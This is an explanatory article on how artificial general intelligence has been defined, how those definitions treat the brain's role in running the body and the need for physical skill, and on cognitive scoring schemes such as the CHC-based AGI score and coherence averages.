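# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and how much of the human brain they must match

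## What AGI means and how the brain entered the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is competent at a broad range of tasks. People usually explain how broad by comparison with humans, saying that an AGI could do whatever a person can do, or could think as well as a person. They disagree about which human abilities to include in the comparison, and some researchers would define AGI without reference to humans. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, decline to define AGI themselves and argue that the familiar word creates a false impression of agreement.

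Forecasts depend heavily on how the target is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about two similar-sounding targets. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Some of that 69-year gap is economic, since automating all labour takes adoption as well as ability.

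A recurring claim in the argument over how to define AGI is that much of the human brain is busy keeping a body alive, which a computer doesn't have to do. People have drawn opposite conclusions from this claim, and which one they can draw depends on how they define AGI.

### Where the term came from

Most AI research has gone into programs that do one thing. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, called this "narrow AI" and gave chess, medical diagnosis, driving and theorem-proving as examples. A chess program may beat every human player but be unable to play draughts. The aim of AGI is a program that handles many kinds of problem and can learn kinds its makers did not prepare it for.

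The earliest reported use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and automated war industries would make military confrontations unstable, and he needed a name for the kind of AI that could run them. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

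So the definition referred to the brain from the start, but only as a measure of size. Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace human brains in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec's extrapolation that computers would equal brains, cost for cost, within a few decades. This style of reasoning goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1950 estimate of the brain's storage capacity. The philosopher Bostrom (1997) used the same measure later that year when he defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He did not specify what it had to be made of, and even allowed for cultured brain tissue.

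*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". The shortened version reads as a standard for human work in general, while the original was about industrial and military work.

The term caught on only after others reinvented it. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial, since narrow AI is also real, and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he didn't love the phrase but preferred it to the other options, and that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years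 later. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date his suggestion to 2001 and say he did not know of Gubrud's work.

The obvious alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using. Goertzel had two objections to it. First, its opposite is "weak AI", which poorly describes a program that can beat grandmasters. Second, philosophers had given "strong AI" another meaning that "AGI" did not carry. They used it for the thesis, which Goertzel credits to John Searle's discussion of the subject, that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

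Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006. A workshop was held in Bethesda, Maryland, the same year, and an annual conference series began in Memphis in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said the workshop brought out researchers who had kept quiet about their interest in general intelligence to protect their reputations. He also kept the conferences neutral about method, because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one method.

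The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the new label, AGI, to Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative that divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work later proved useful to everyone.

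### What a machine would have to match

A definition of AGI can set its standard by the brain's mechanism, by a person's abilities, or by generality as such.

Mechanism is the most demanding standard. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, require a particular internal organisation, including built-in directives and a way of fusing the senses that they call embodied. They want the brain's principles of organisation implemented on silicon and do not require living tissue. Their main argument is that a definition covering only outward performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build.

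Most current definitions use abilities instead, so they must specify which ones. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and excludes physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties and take no position on how a system achieves them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates definitions that require a machine to perform any human intellectual task from those that require it to learn any such task, and finds a loophole in each. A large enough collection of narrow skills could come close to satisfying a performance definition, and the results of training on a broad enough body of material could be mistaken for the ability to learn.

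Generality can be defined without reference to humans. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure called universal intelligence, which averages a system's competence over all computable environments. One reason to look beyond humans is that people are not very general. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that much of human intelligence is devoted to situations our ancestors met, such as social life, vision and the control of movement. Outside those, people rely on slow aids like written mathematics. Goertzel doubts that any real system could be totally general either. Goertzel (2007) placed AGI research between narrow AI, which he described as easier in practice, and the study of totally general AI, which he described as easier mathematically.

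Gubrud's definition takes its list of uses from the human-work standard and its demand for general knowledge from the generality standard. Its phrase about complexity and speed doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because it concerns how much machinery there is, not how the machinery works or what it can do.

The choice between defining AGI by mechanism and defining it by abilities rests on the difference between *human-level* and *human-like*, which ordinary speech blurs. A human-level system performs as well as people do, by whatever means, while a human-like system uses processes similar to those in people. To multiply two eight-digit numbers, a person recalls times tables, writes down partial results, carries digits and sometimes makes mistakes. A pocket calculator gets the answer at once by switching binary circuits, so at this task it is far above human level and not at all human-like.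 A program that imitated the person, including the mistakes, would be human-like but much worse at multiplication than the calculator. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the two properties logically independent, and the example supports this for arithmetic. Whether each can exist without the other across the whole range of human thought has to be settled by evidence rather than by definition.

The body entered the AGI literature through the distinction between what is sufficient for general intelligence and what is necessary for it. Turing had proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for a human in typed conversation. Pennachin and Goertzel agreed that such imitation was sufficient for general intelligence but did not think it was necessary. They thought a program without a human-like body could hardly be expected to talk convincingly about sex, ageing or having the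 flu. They did not think this would show that the program lacked intelligence, so they saw it as a reason not to require imitation of a human.

### The brain and the body it runs

The basic unit of the brain is the neuron, a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own along a fibre. The signal crosses to the next cell at a synapse, where it releases chemicals that raise or lower that cell's activity. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

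The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer, a few millimetres thick, of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. Most of the brain's information processing happens in the cortex, according to *Brain Basics*, a guide from NINDS, the US government's neurology institute. Cortical areas at the back of the head process images from the eyes, a region towards the rear of each frontal lobe controls voluntary movement, and other frontal areas take part in planning and reasoning. The cerebellum, which sits below the cerebrum, coordinates movement and helps with learned movements such as playing the piano.

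The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. AboutKidsHealth's *an overview of the brain* lists breathing, blood pressure, heart rhythm and sleep among the functions the brainstem controls. The hypothalamus, which sits above the brainstem, is about the size of a pearl. It controls hunger, thirst and body temperature, as StayWell's *Understanding the Brain* explains, and acts on many hormones through the pituitary gland.

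Bodily regulation is the brain's control of breathing, circulation, temperature, hormones, digestion and energy use. Some of this control is reactive, such as shivering when the body gets cold. The brain also regulates the body in advance, which physiologists call allostasis. *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines allostasis as anticipating the body's energy needs and preparing to meet them before they arise. One example is a rise in blood pressure as a person prepares to stand, rather than after they begin to feel faint.

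To regulate the body, the brain needs information about it. Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, and *Interplay Between Cortical and Neurocardiac Interoceptive Processes* (2025) gives hunger, thirst and pain as familiar examples. Zhang and colleagues draw a parallel between how the brain processes signals from the outside world to move the skeleton and how it models the body's interior to support allostasis. The system they describe extends beyond the brainstem and hypothalamus well into the cortex, so the simple map above cannot show how much of the brain helps regulate the body.

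A person running for a bus does all of this at once. The eyes follow the bus (perception), the legs run (movement), and the brain speeds up the heart and breathing (regulation). The brain also keeps track of the body's condition, some of which the runner feels as breathlessness.

Popular versions of the biological claim do not separate perception, movement and the regulation of the body. Someone who hears that most of the brain is there "to run the body" may be counting the visual areas, the motor cortex and the whole cerebellum along with the centres that control breathing. The resulting figure is large, but too broad to use as it stands in an argument about AGI. Burnell and colleagues include perception among their ten faculties, so anyone who adopts their definition cannot dismiss the visual cortex as merely serving the body. Definitions differ on whether AGI needs skilled movement, but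 this does not change the share of the brain that regulates digestion and blood pressure.

### The biological claim and three inferences from it

*Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain* (2022) argues that the brain's "fundamental job" is to regulate the body's internal systems efficiently while an animal moves through its surroundings. The argument is partly evolutionary. As vertebrates grew larger, they acquired kidneys, lungs, more elaborate circulation and better senses, and these added systems needed more coordination. Prediction helped because an animal that corrects itself only after an error may not survive the error. It may also have saved energy, since a brain needs less energy to encode signals it already expects.

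This claim is about the brain's purpose. It is easy to confuse with the claim that a large share of the brain's tissue or energy goes to regulating the body, but either could be true without the other. Regulating the body could be the brain's original purpose even if most of its tissue and energy now serve other functions.

Some people infer from the claim about quantity that AGI needs less than a whole brain. Much as Gubrud did, they use the brain to measure how much machinery general intelligence requires, and then they subtract whatever serves the body. This works only if bodily regulation takes up a substantial part of the brain and that part can be separated from the parts that think. Leaving out that tissue must also reduce the computation required. It may not, because a region can be large and do little computing that a machine would need to reproduce.

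Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the claim about purpose, that AGI is impossible without a body. If perception, memory and decision-making evolved to serve regulation and still depend on it, then thinking cannot be separated from regulation. Zhang and colleagues raise the hypothesis that signals from inside the body help to shape basic brain dynamics generally. But this hypothesis is about brains, and extending the argument to machines requires the further premise that nothing organised differently from a brain could be generally intelligent. People who define AGI by mechanism can accept that premise more easily than people who define it by abilities. The argument also implies that a robot body would not be enough, because cameras and arms give a machine perception and movement but no metabolism to maintain.

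A third group denies that the claim has any bearing on machines. They reason that how evolution divided up the brain is a fact about only one way of producing intelligence, and that the designers of the pocket calculator didn't need to know which parts of the cortex do arithmetic. Gubrud himself expected AI to be "only roughly anthropomorphic". This position depends on machines being able to reach human level by unfamiliar means across the whole range of abilities, not only in arithmetic. It also makes it harder to argue that a computer is powerful enough for AGI because it matches the brain in size or speed, since that argument also treats the brain as a guide to machines.

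## The view that AGI must match everything a person can do, physical skills included

The broadest human standard for AGI includes everything people can do, both physical and mental. A program that could plan a dinner but not cook it would not meet this standard. Gubrud's definition already tended toward it, since running a mine or fighting a battle involves much physical work.

Part of the case for including physical skills rests on why narrower definitions left them out. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, researchers excluded physical skills because they were hard to achieve, which is a poor reason to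 think AGI doesn't need them.

The physical world is also a demanding test of generality. An exam question usually includes everything needed to answer it, while a robot in a stranger's kitchen has no instructions to follow. *Robots That Rove*, a 1985 essay by Moravec, warns that a mobile robot is free to wander a varied world until it meets the one combination of circumstances that makes its programmer's plan fail. A robot that still copes can handle situations its makers did not prepare it for, which is what AGI researchers originally wanted.

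### Tests that need a body

Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky said it would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Greasing a car and having a fight need a body, but Minsky didn't treat them as a different kind of requirement from the others. That was natural at the time, as the article, written for Life magazine, was about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could push a ramp up to a platform, roll up it and shove a block off the edge. Minsky's list was not a test, though, because he didn't specify how well the machine had to do each thing.

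The coffee test is more exact. It is based on a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who is usually credited with the test itself. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces it to a July 2007 PC World interview in which Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever be able to make coffee in a house it had not seen before. A participant in a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee turned the prediction into a test and described it in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*.

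*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the full conditions for the coffee test. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot has to knock or ring, explain itself and wait to be invited in. It then has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

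Much of the difficulty in the coffee test comes from working in an unfamiliar home. The robot has to notice if it has knocked on the wrong door, and it must not bump into the pets. If some of the equipment is missing, it has to work out what will still function. For example, a drip pot works without its top, but a percolator doesn't. Adams and colleagues think a ten-year-old could make the coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They also think cheating would be uneconomical, because a team could store details of every coffee machine on the market in a database but could not script the movements for every arrangement of cupboards and worktops. The cheapest way to pass would be to build a robot that can learn household chores in general.

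Nils Nilsson, who had helped lead the Stanford robot project, proposed a much broader test in 2005. His "employment test" measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that AI programs can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 occupations. At least eight are mainly manual, including roofer's helper, dishwasher, farm worker and small engine repairer. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was too difficult. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointed out that humans do all of those things.

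Nilsson's test requires only that AI be able to automate the jobs, whether or not any employer uses it to do so. The result therefore doesn't depend on how long employers take to adopt AI, a delay that complicates survey questions about automating all labour.

Another objection is that no single person could pass the test. MIRI's post concedes this but suggests that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the vocational exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. That fits Nilsson's goal of one educable system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. But passing the test doesn't guarantee such a system. A large enough collection of narrow programs, which Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement", could satisfy this and other performance definitions.

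Forecasters have used a smaller physical task. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict when a single system would meet several conditions, one of them robotic. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware. This is much less demanding than the coffee test, because the robot is given a specified object to build and instructions for building it, and doesn't have to deal with a stranger. It also needs to succeed only once, so a robot that usually failed could still qualify.

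### The argument from evolutionary time

Moravec and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that physical skill makes up most of intelligence and that reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top.

Their evidence is the order in which abilities evolved. In *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks (1991) pointed out that the ability to move, sense and interact with the environment took most of evolutionary history to develop. He inferred that this was probably the hardest part, and that problem-solving, language and expert knowledge were relatively simple to add afterwards. Moravec called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and thought it worked only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of how to perceive and move supported it. Animals have been evolving these older skills for over 500 million years.

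The argument would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard to automate, and vice versa. People find walking easy because evolution has had so long to refine the machinery for it, and they find long multiplication hard because they must do it with machinery that evolved for something else.

But the time evolution took is an unreliable measure of difficulty. Abstract thought may have come late because few animals would have benefited from it. It may also have been hard to evolve, which is the opposite of what Brooks inferred. Engineers also don't need every intermediate version of a machine to survive and breed, as evolution does with animals.

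AI's progress supports only half of Moravec's argument. Reasoning has proved easier to automate than housework. But Moravec also held that reasoning depends on sensorimotor knowledge, and AI systems have become very good at reasoning without first acquiring an animal's physical skills. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A defender of Moravec can reply that such models learn about the physical world second-hand, from text written by people with bodies, though the models themselves did not have to move to gain that knowledge.

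### The embodied Turing test

A group of 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, turned the evolutionary argument into a research programme. Their paper, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), proposed an "embodied Turing test", and Nature Communications published a version in 2023. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes this test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal, much as a machine passes Turing's original test by conversing like a person. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

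Zador and colleagues would start by matching worms and flies, then move up through fish and rodents to primates. Neuroscientists already have detailed recordings of how these animals behave and what their neurons do at the time, so researchers could evaluate an artificial animal using data as well as a judge's impression. Almost all animals share certain core skills, so the group expects that a system that reproduces one species would be fairly easy to adapt to others, possibly even to humans. Matching animals would then be most of the work of building general AI, with a much smaller step left to reach human level.

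This proposal would be too weak as a definition of AGI, because a perfect artificial squirrel could not hold a conversation or pass any of Nilsson's vocational tests. It makes more sense as a claim about the best route to AGI. It is harder to defend as a claim about the only route, now that language models have gone a long way towards human-level reasoning without first matching an animal's physical skills. The programme continues, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a later roadmap, includes prediction through interaction among its organising principles.

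### Physical skill without a living body

On this view, AGI requires perception and skilled movement but not bodily regulation. An artificial squirrel, for example, would have to forage as convincingly as a hungry real one, but it would not need a stomach. Similarly, a robot that makes coffee in someone's home can run on a battery that a technician charges, and the householder need not care how it keeps its temperature steady.

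This view limits what its supporters can conclude from the claim that much of the brain runs the body. They can leave out the circuits that control digestion, hormones and blood pressure, but not the visual areas, the motor cortex or the cerebellum's work on movement, because a robot needs something that does the same jobs.

### The objection from paralysis

Stephen Hawking did theoretical physics for decades while almost completely paralysed. He could not have made coffee in anyone's kitchen, but nobody would conclude that he lacked general intelligence, so the ability to move cannot be necessary for it.

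The usual reply is that someone like Hawking, who became paralysed as an adult, had already learned to act as a child and kept what he learned from it. Adams and colleagues base part of their map of human abilities on the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that infants spend their first two years acquiring skills such as reaching, grasping and crawling, and only then develop the capacity to represent their experiences mentally. On this reply, paralysis shows that a mind can survive the loss of movement, but not that it could have developed without any.

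Wozniak gave a similar explanation for why making coffee is difficult, claiming that people take 20 years to learn it. A critic on the Charcoal Design website objected that Wozniak was confusing learning with problem-solving, since anyone can find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house within seconds. But people can do that because they have been in many other kitchens.

However, this reply changes the requirement from being able to move to having once learned to move, which neither the coffee test nor the employment test checks. It is also less convincing when applied to people who have never been able to walk or grasp but who talk and reason like anyone else. They can usually see, hear, and act on the world by directing other people, but they have had far less of the practice that Piaget described.

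Defenders of the wide view have a better answer, which is that the objection would exclude too much. Blind people have general intelligence, so by that reasoning sight is unnecessary. People with severe amnesia can still reason, so forming new memories is unnecessary too. Anyone who argued this way could remove perception and memory from Burnell and colleagues' list of cognitive faculties as easily as movement from Nilsson's list of jobs. A standard for machines can describe what a typical adult can do without implying that a person who cannot do part of it is unintelligent.

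A paralysed person could also pass a modified coffee test by telling a helper what to do. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* describes a similar trial from December 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 directed a human. The model made three mistakes that it could not recover from without the human's help. An experienced person would need about seven minutes for the job, by the post's estimate, so the model failed about once for every 2.3 minutes of human work. This was a single trial, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so the figure is a poor guide to what current models can do. But a human did the physical work, so the model's failures must have come from perception or judgement.

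### Robots in 2026

The Queensland Brain Institute similarly considers robots such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas agile enough to do housework and blames their failures on computers that are bad at making sense of the world. If that is right, the coffee test does measure something about intelligence. If the main obstacle were weak motors or clumsy fingers, a robot with highly intelligent software could still fail the test.

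Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, they would make about 64,000 in 2026. These figures don't measure how skilled the robots are, and Epoch AI treats humanoids capable enough to help build more robots as a later development.

There is less evidence about how well robots perform in unfamiliar homes. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), a July commentary for investors, still treated a robot's ability to make a cup of coffee as an open question. Traders in a small prediction market put the chance that a robot will pass the coffee test before 2029 at 56%, but with so few traders, that estimate isn't very reliable.

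Many more people have forecast Barnett's question, which includes the model car task. In October 2025, they estimated that the first system to meet all the conditions would arrive in October 2033. By mid-2026, the Metaculus median had moved to November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for a companion question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot, was September 2027. Robotics can't explain all of the three-year gap, because the questions' other conditions also differ. The November 2030 date is close to a guess from around 2010 in Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?*, that robots would be usable in another decade and skilful a decade after that.

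## The view that only cognitive abilities count

Many researchers think a definition of AGI should cover only a machine's cognitive abilities, not its sensors and limbs. Turing liked his conversation test partly because it separated a person's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. A robot with intelligent software could fail the coffee test just because its gripper was clumsy, and a purely cognitive test would avoid that problem.

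A cognitive standard also fits many of the reasons people care about AGI. A system that could do scientific research or design its own successors would matter a great deal even if it couldn't do physical tasks like washing dishes. If the definition required physical skill, such a system wouldn't count as AGI until robotics had advanced enough to provide it.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors worked this view out in detail in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. They score AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI, which they define as matching the cognitive abilities of one well-educated adult. A machine therefore doesn't have to know what every specialist knows. The paper uses a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical work, which AGI doesn't have to do.

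### The theory of human abilities behind the score

The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people large batteries of short tests and looking at which scores rose and fell together. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to do well on tests of general knowledge. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find clusters of related scores, and they interpret each cluster as a sign of an underlying ability.

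CHC theory arranges these abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a list in order. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top layer is a single factor, general intelligence, which the theory includes because people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others too. Since the late 1990s, the makers of almost all the major intelligence tests given one-to-one have followed CHC theory, openly or in effect.

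The theory includes bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI score with a list of 16 broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Five of the 16 are bodily: smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, motor skill and motor speed. Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped these five, along with specialist knowledge. They then merged two kinds of mental speed and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, leaving ten domains.

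AI researchers chose to leave out physical skill rather than basing the exclusion on a finding about human abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, similarly distinguishes CHC theory, which originated independently, from the later choices about how to adapt and weight the tests for machines. It also credits the definition with an important strength, which is that the theory fixed the list of domains in advance, so a developer can't pass by picking the ones its system is good at.

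Hendrycks and his co-authors say they exclude motor skill because they want their score to reflect the mind itself and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is a good reason to ignore the strength of a robot's motors, but a weaker reason to ignore motor skill, because much of motor skill is control. Someone learning the piano, for example, gets better at controlling the fingers they already have. The paper already separates processing from hardware for sight, since it tests how well a system interprets an image and not how good its camera is. A tester could do the same for movement by giving every system the same robot arm.

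Some of the scored tests still relate to physical action. The speed domain includes reaction times and a test of how fast a system can draw circles with a mouse. In one visual reasoning task, the system must choose the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, though it doesn't have to pull the zip.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The paper makes each domain worth 10% of the total to reward breadth. The table gives one example task from each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

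| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and limited flights | 0% | 7% |
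| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
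| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These totals are less exact than they look, because two careful graders could score the same system differently. The paper describes tasks and gives examples but does not supply a fixed exam, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This keeps developers from raising a score by training on known questions.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute most of the 30-point gain to improvements in images, audio and mathematics, and to a larger context window (the amount of material a model can consider at once). Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition.

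Both models score zero on storing long-term memories. GPT-5 could use what a person told it earlier in a conversation, but it could not learn anything lasting from the conversation. Developers work around this by putting weeks of notes or a whole codebase into the context window. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". It argues that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

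Memory storage accounts for 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 loses. Another 16 come from visual processing, auditory processing and working memory, and every point it loses in working memory is on a task involving sounds or images. Problems with perception may also explain some of its losses in reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text. An engineer found that enlarging a visual logic puzzle, without changing its logic, made models much worse at solving it.

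A cognitive definition therefore excludes physical movement but includes sight and hearing. Anyone who uses it to argue that AGI needs less than a whole brain can leave out the areas for movement, touch and smell and the circuits that regulate the body, but must keep the visual and auditory areas.

No scores appear to have been published for the models of 2026. The *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and Jolakoski and colleagues were using the 2025 figures in September. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so GPT-5's score of 57% is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The executives who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived named no definition or test, as the AGI Society pointed out.

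Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their essay, he wrote that the newest models had made him more confident in those dates.

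### How much depends on leaving out physical skill

If the paper counted physical skill as an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others, and GPT-5 scored zero on it because it has no body, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 52%. If physical skill made up half of the total, GPT-5 would score 28.5%. The 52% and 28.5% figures are calculated from the paper's published scores and do not appear in it.

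Zero is a harsh assumption, since GPT-5 might show some physical skill if an engineer connected it to a robot. Even at zero, an eleventh domain changes little for a model that already falls far short of 100%. Excluding physical skill would matter much more for a system with full marks in all ten domains, which would be AGI under the existing definition. If that system had no physical skill, it would score 91% with an eleventh domain added, or 50% if physical skill carried half the weight.

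*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) both include a generality score for computer models of thought. Half of the score is the average of four reasoning domains from CHC theory. The other half is a single sensory and motor domain, included because of evidence that the body is central to human cognition. A model with perfect reasoning and no sensorimotor ability would score 0.5 out of 1.

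These papers examine how closely a model resembles human thinking, so they concern human-like systems rather than human-level ones. That makes a heavy weight for the body easier to justify than it would be for AGI. Still, researchers have used the same theory of human abilities, CHC theory, to support weights of both zero and one half for the body. Counting all 16 of McGrew's broad abilities equally would give the five bodily ones 31% of the total weight. CHC theory can show that motor skill is a distinct human ability, but not how much it should count towards AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

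### Averages that hide weaknesses

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system could score 90% with no ability to store memories, though *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that this kind of amnesia would severely limit the system's use. The paper compares intelligence to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should change. His measure uses a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise uneven scores. For $n$ domains with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the average is

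$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down further. At $p = 0$, which is defined separately, it is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. At $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean. A system that scored 90 in one domain and 10 in another would get 50 from the ordinary average, 30 from the geometric mean and 18 from the harmonic mean.

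Fourati calculates the result for every value of $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 scores 58% at $p = 1$, one point above the total in the original paper. It scores 50% at $p = 0.5$, 16% at $p = 0$ and practically nothing at $p = -1$. Its overall coherence score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

Most of the drop from 58% to 24% is due to GPT-5's zero for memory storage. When Fourati raised that one score to 30%, the coherence measure rose substantially. His formula gives about 55%, while the ordinary average rises only from 58% to 61%. Fourati intends this effect, since he thinks a system with no lasting memory shouldn't count as general. But it makes the result depend on how the measure handles scores near zero. Because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, $10^{-6}$. If he had used 1% of human level instead,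 GPT-5 would have scored about 36%.

The result also depends on how finely the tests divide an ability. When Fourati takes geometric means within each domain, GPT-5's scores for vision, hearing and speed fall almost to zero, and he concludes that even 24% is optimistic. The same calculation would be unfair to people, because the hearing domain includes rhythm and musical judgement. A tone-deaf adult who followed every conversation perfectly could score almost zero for hearing.

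Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Fourati cites these results as outside support for the 24% figure, since they are closer to it than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

Including the body in the definition lowers the coherence score more than it lowers an ordinary average, though this doesn't settle whether the body belongs there. If physical skill were added as an eleventh domain and again scored zero, GPT-5's coherence score would fall from 24% to about 19%, a loss of about a fifth, compared with about a tenth for the ordinary average. A system that was perfect in the other ten domains would lose nine points from its ordinary average and far more from its coherence score. People who think that general intelligence is only as strong as its weakest part therefore need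 to be especially sure which domains belong in the definition.

### Whether abilities found in people describe machines

Factor analysis identifies cognitive abilities from differences in people's test results, and the data included no AI systems. The abilities it finds may reflect how human brains develop, and a machine's abilities could be grouped differently.

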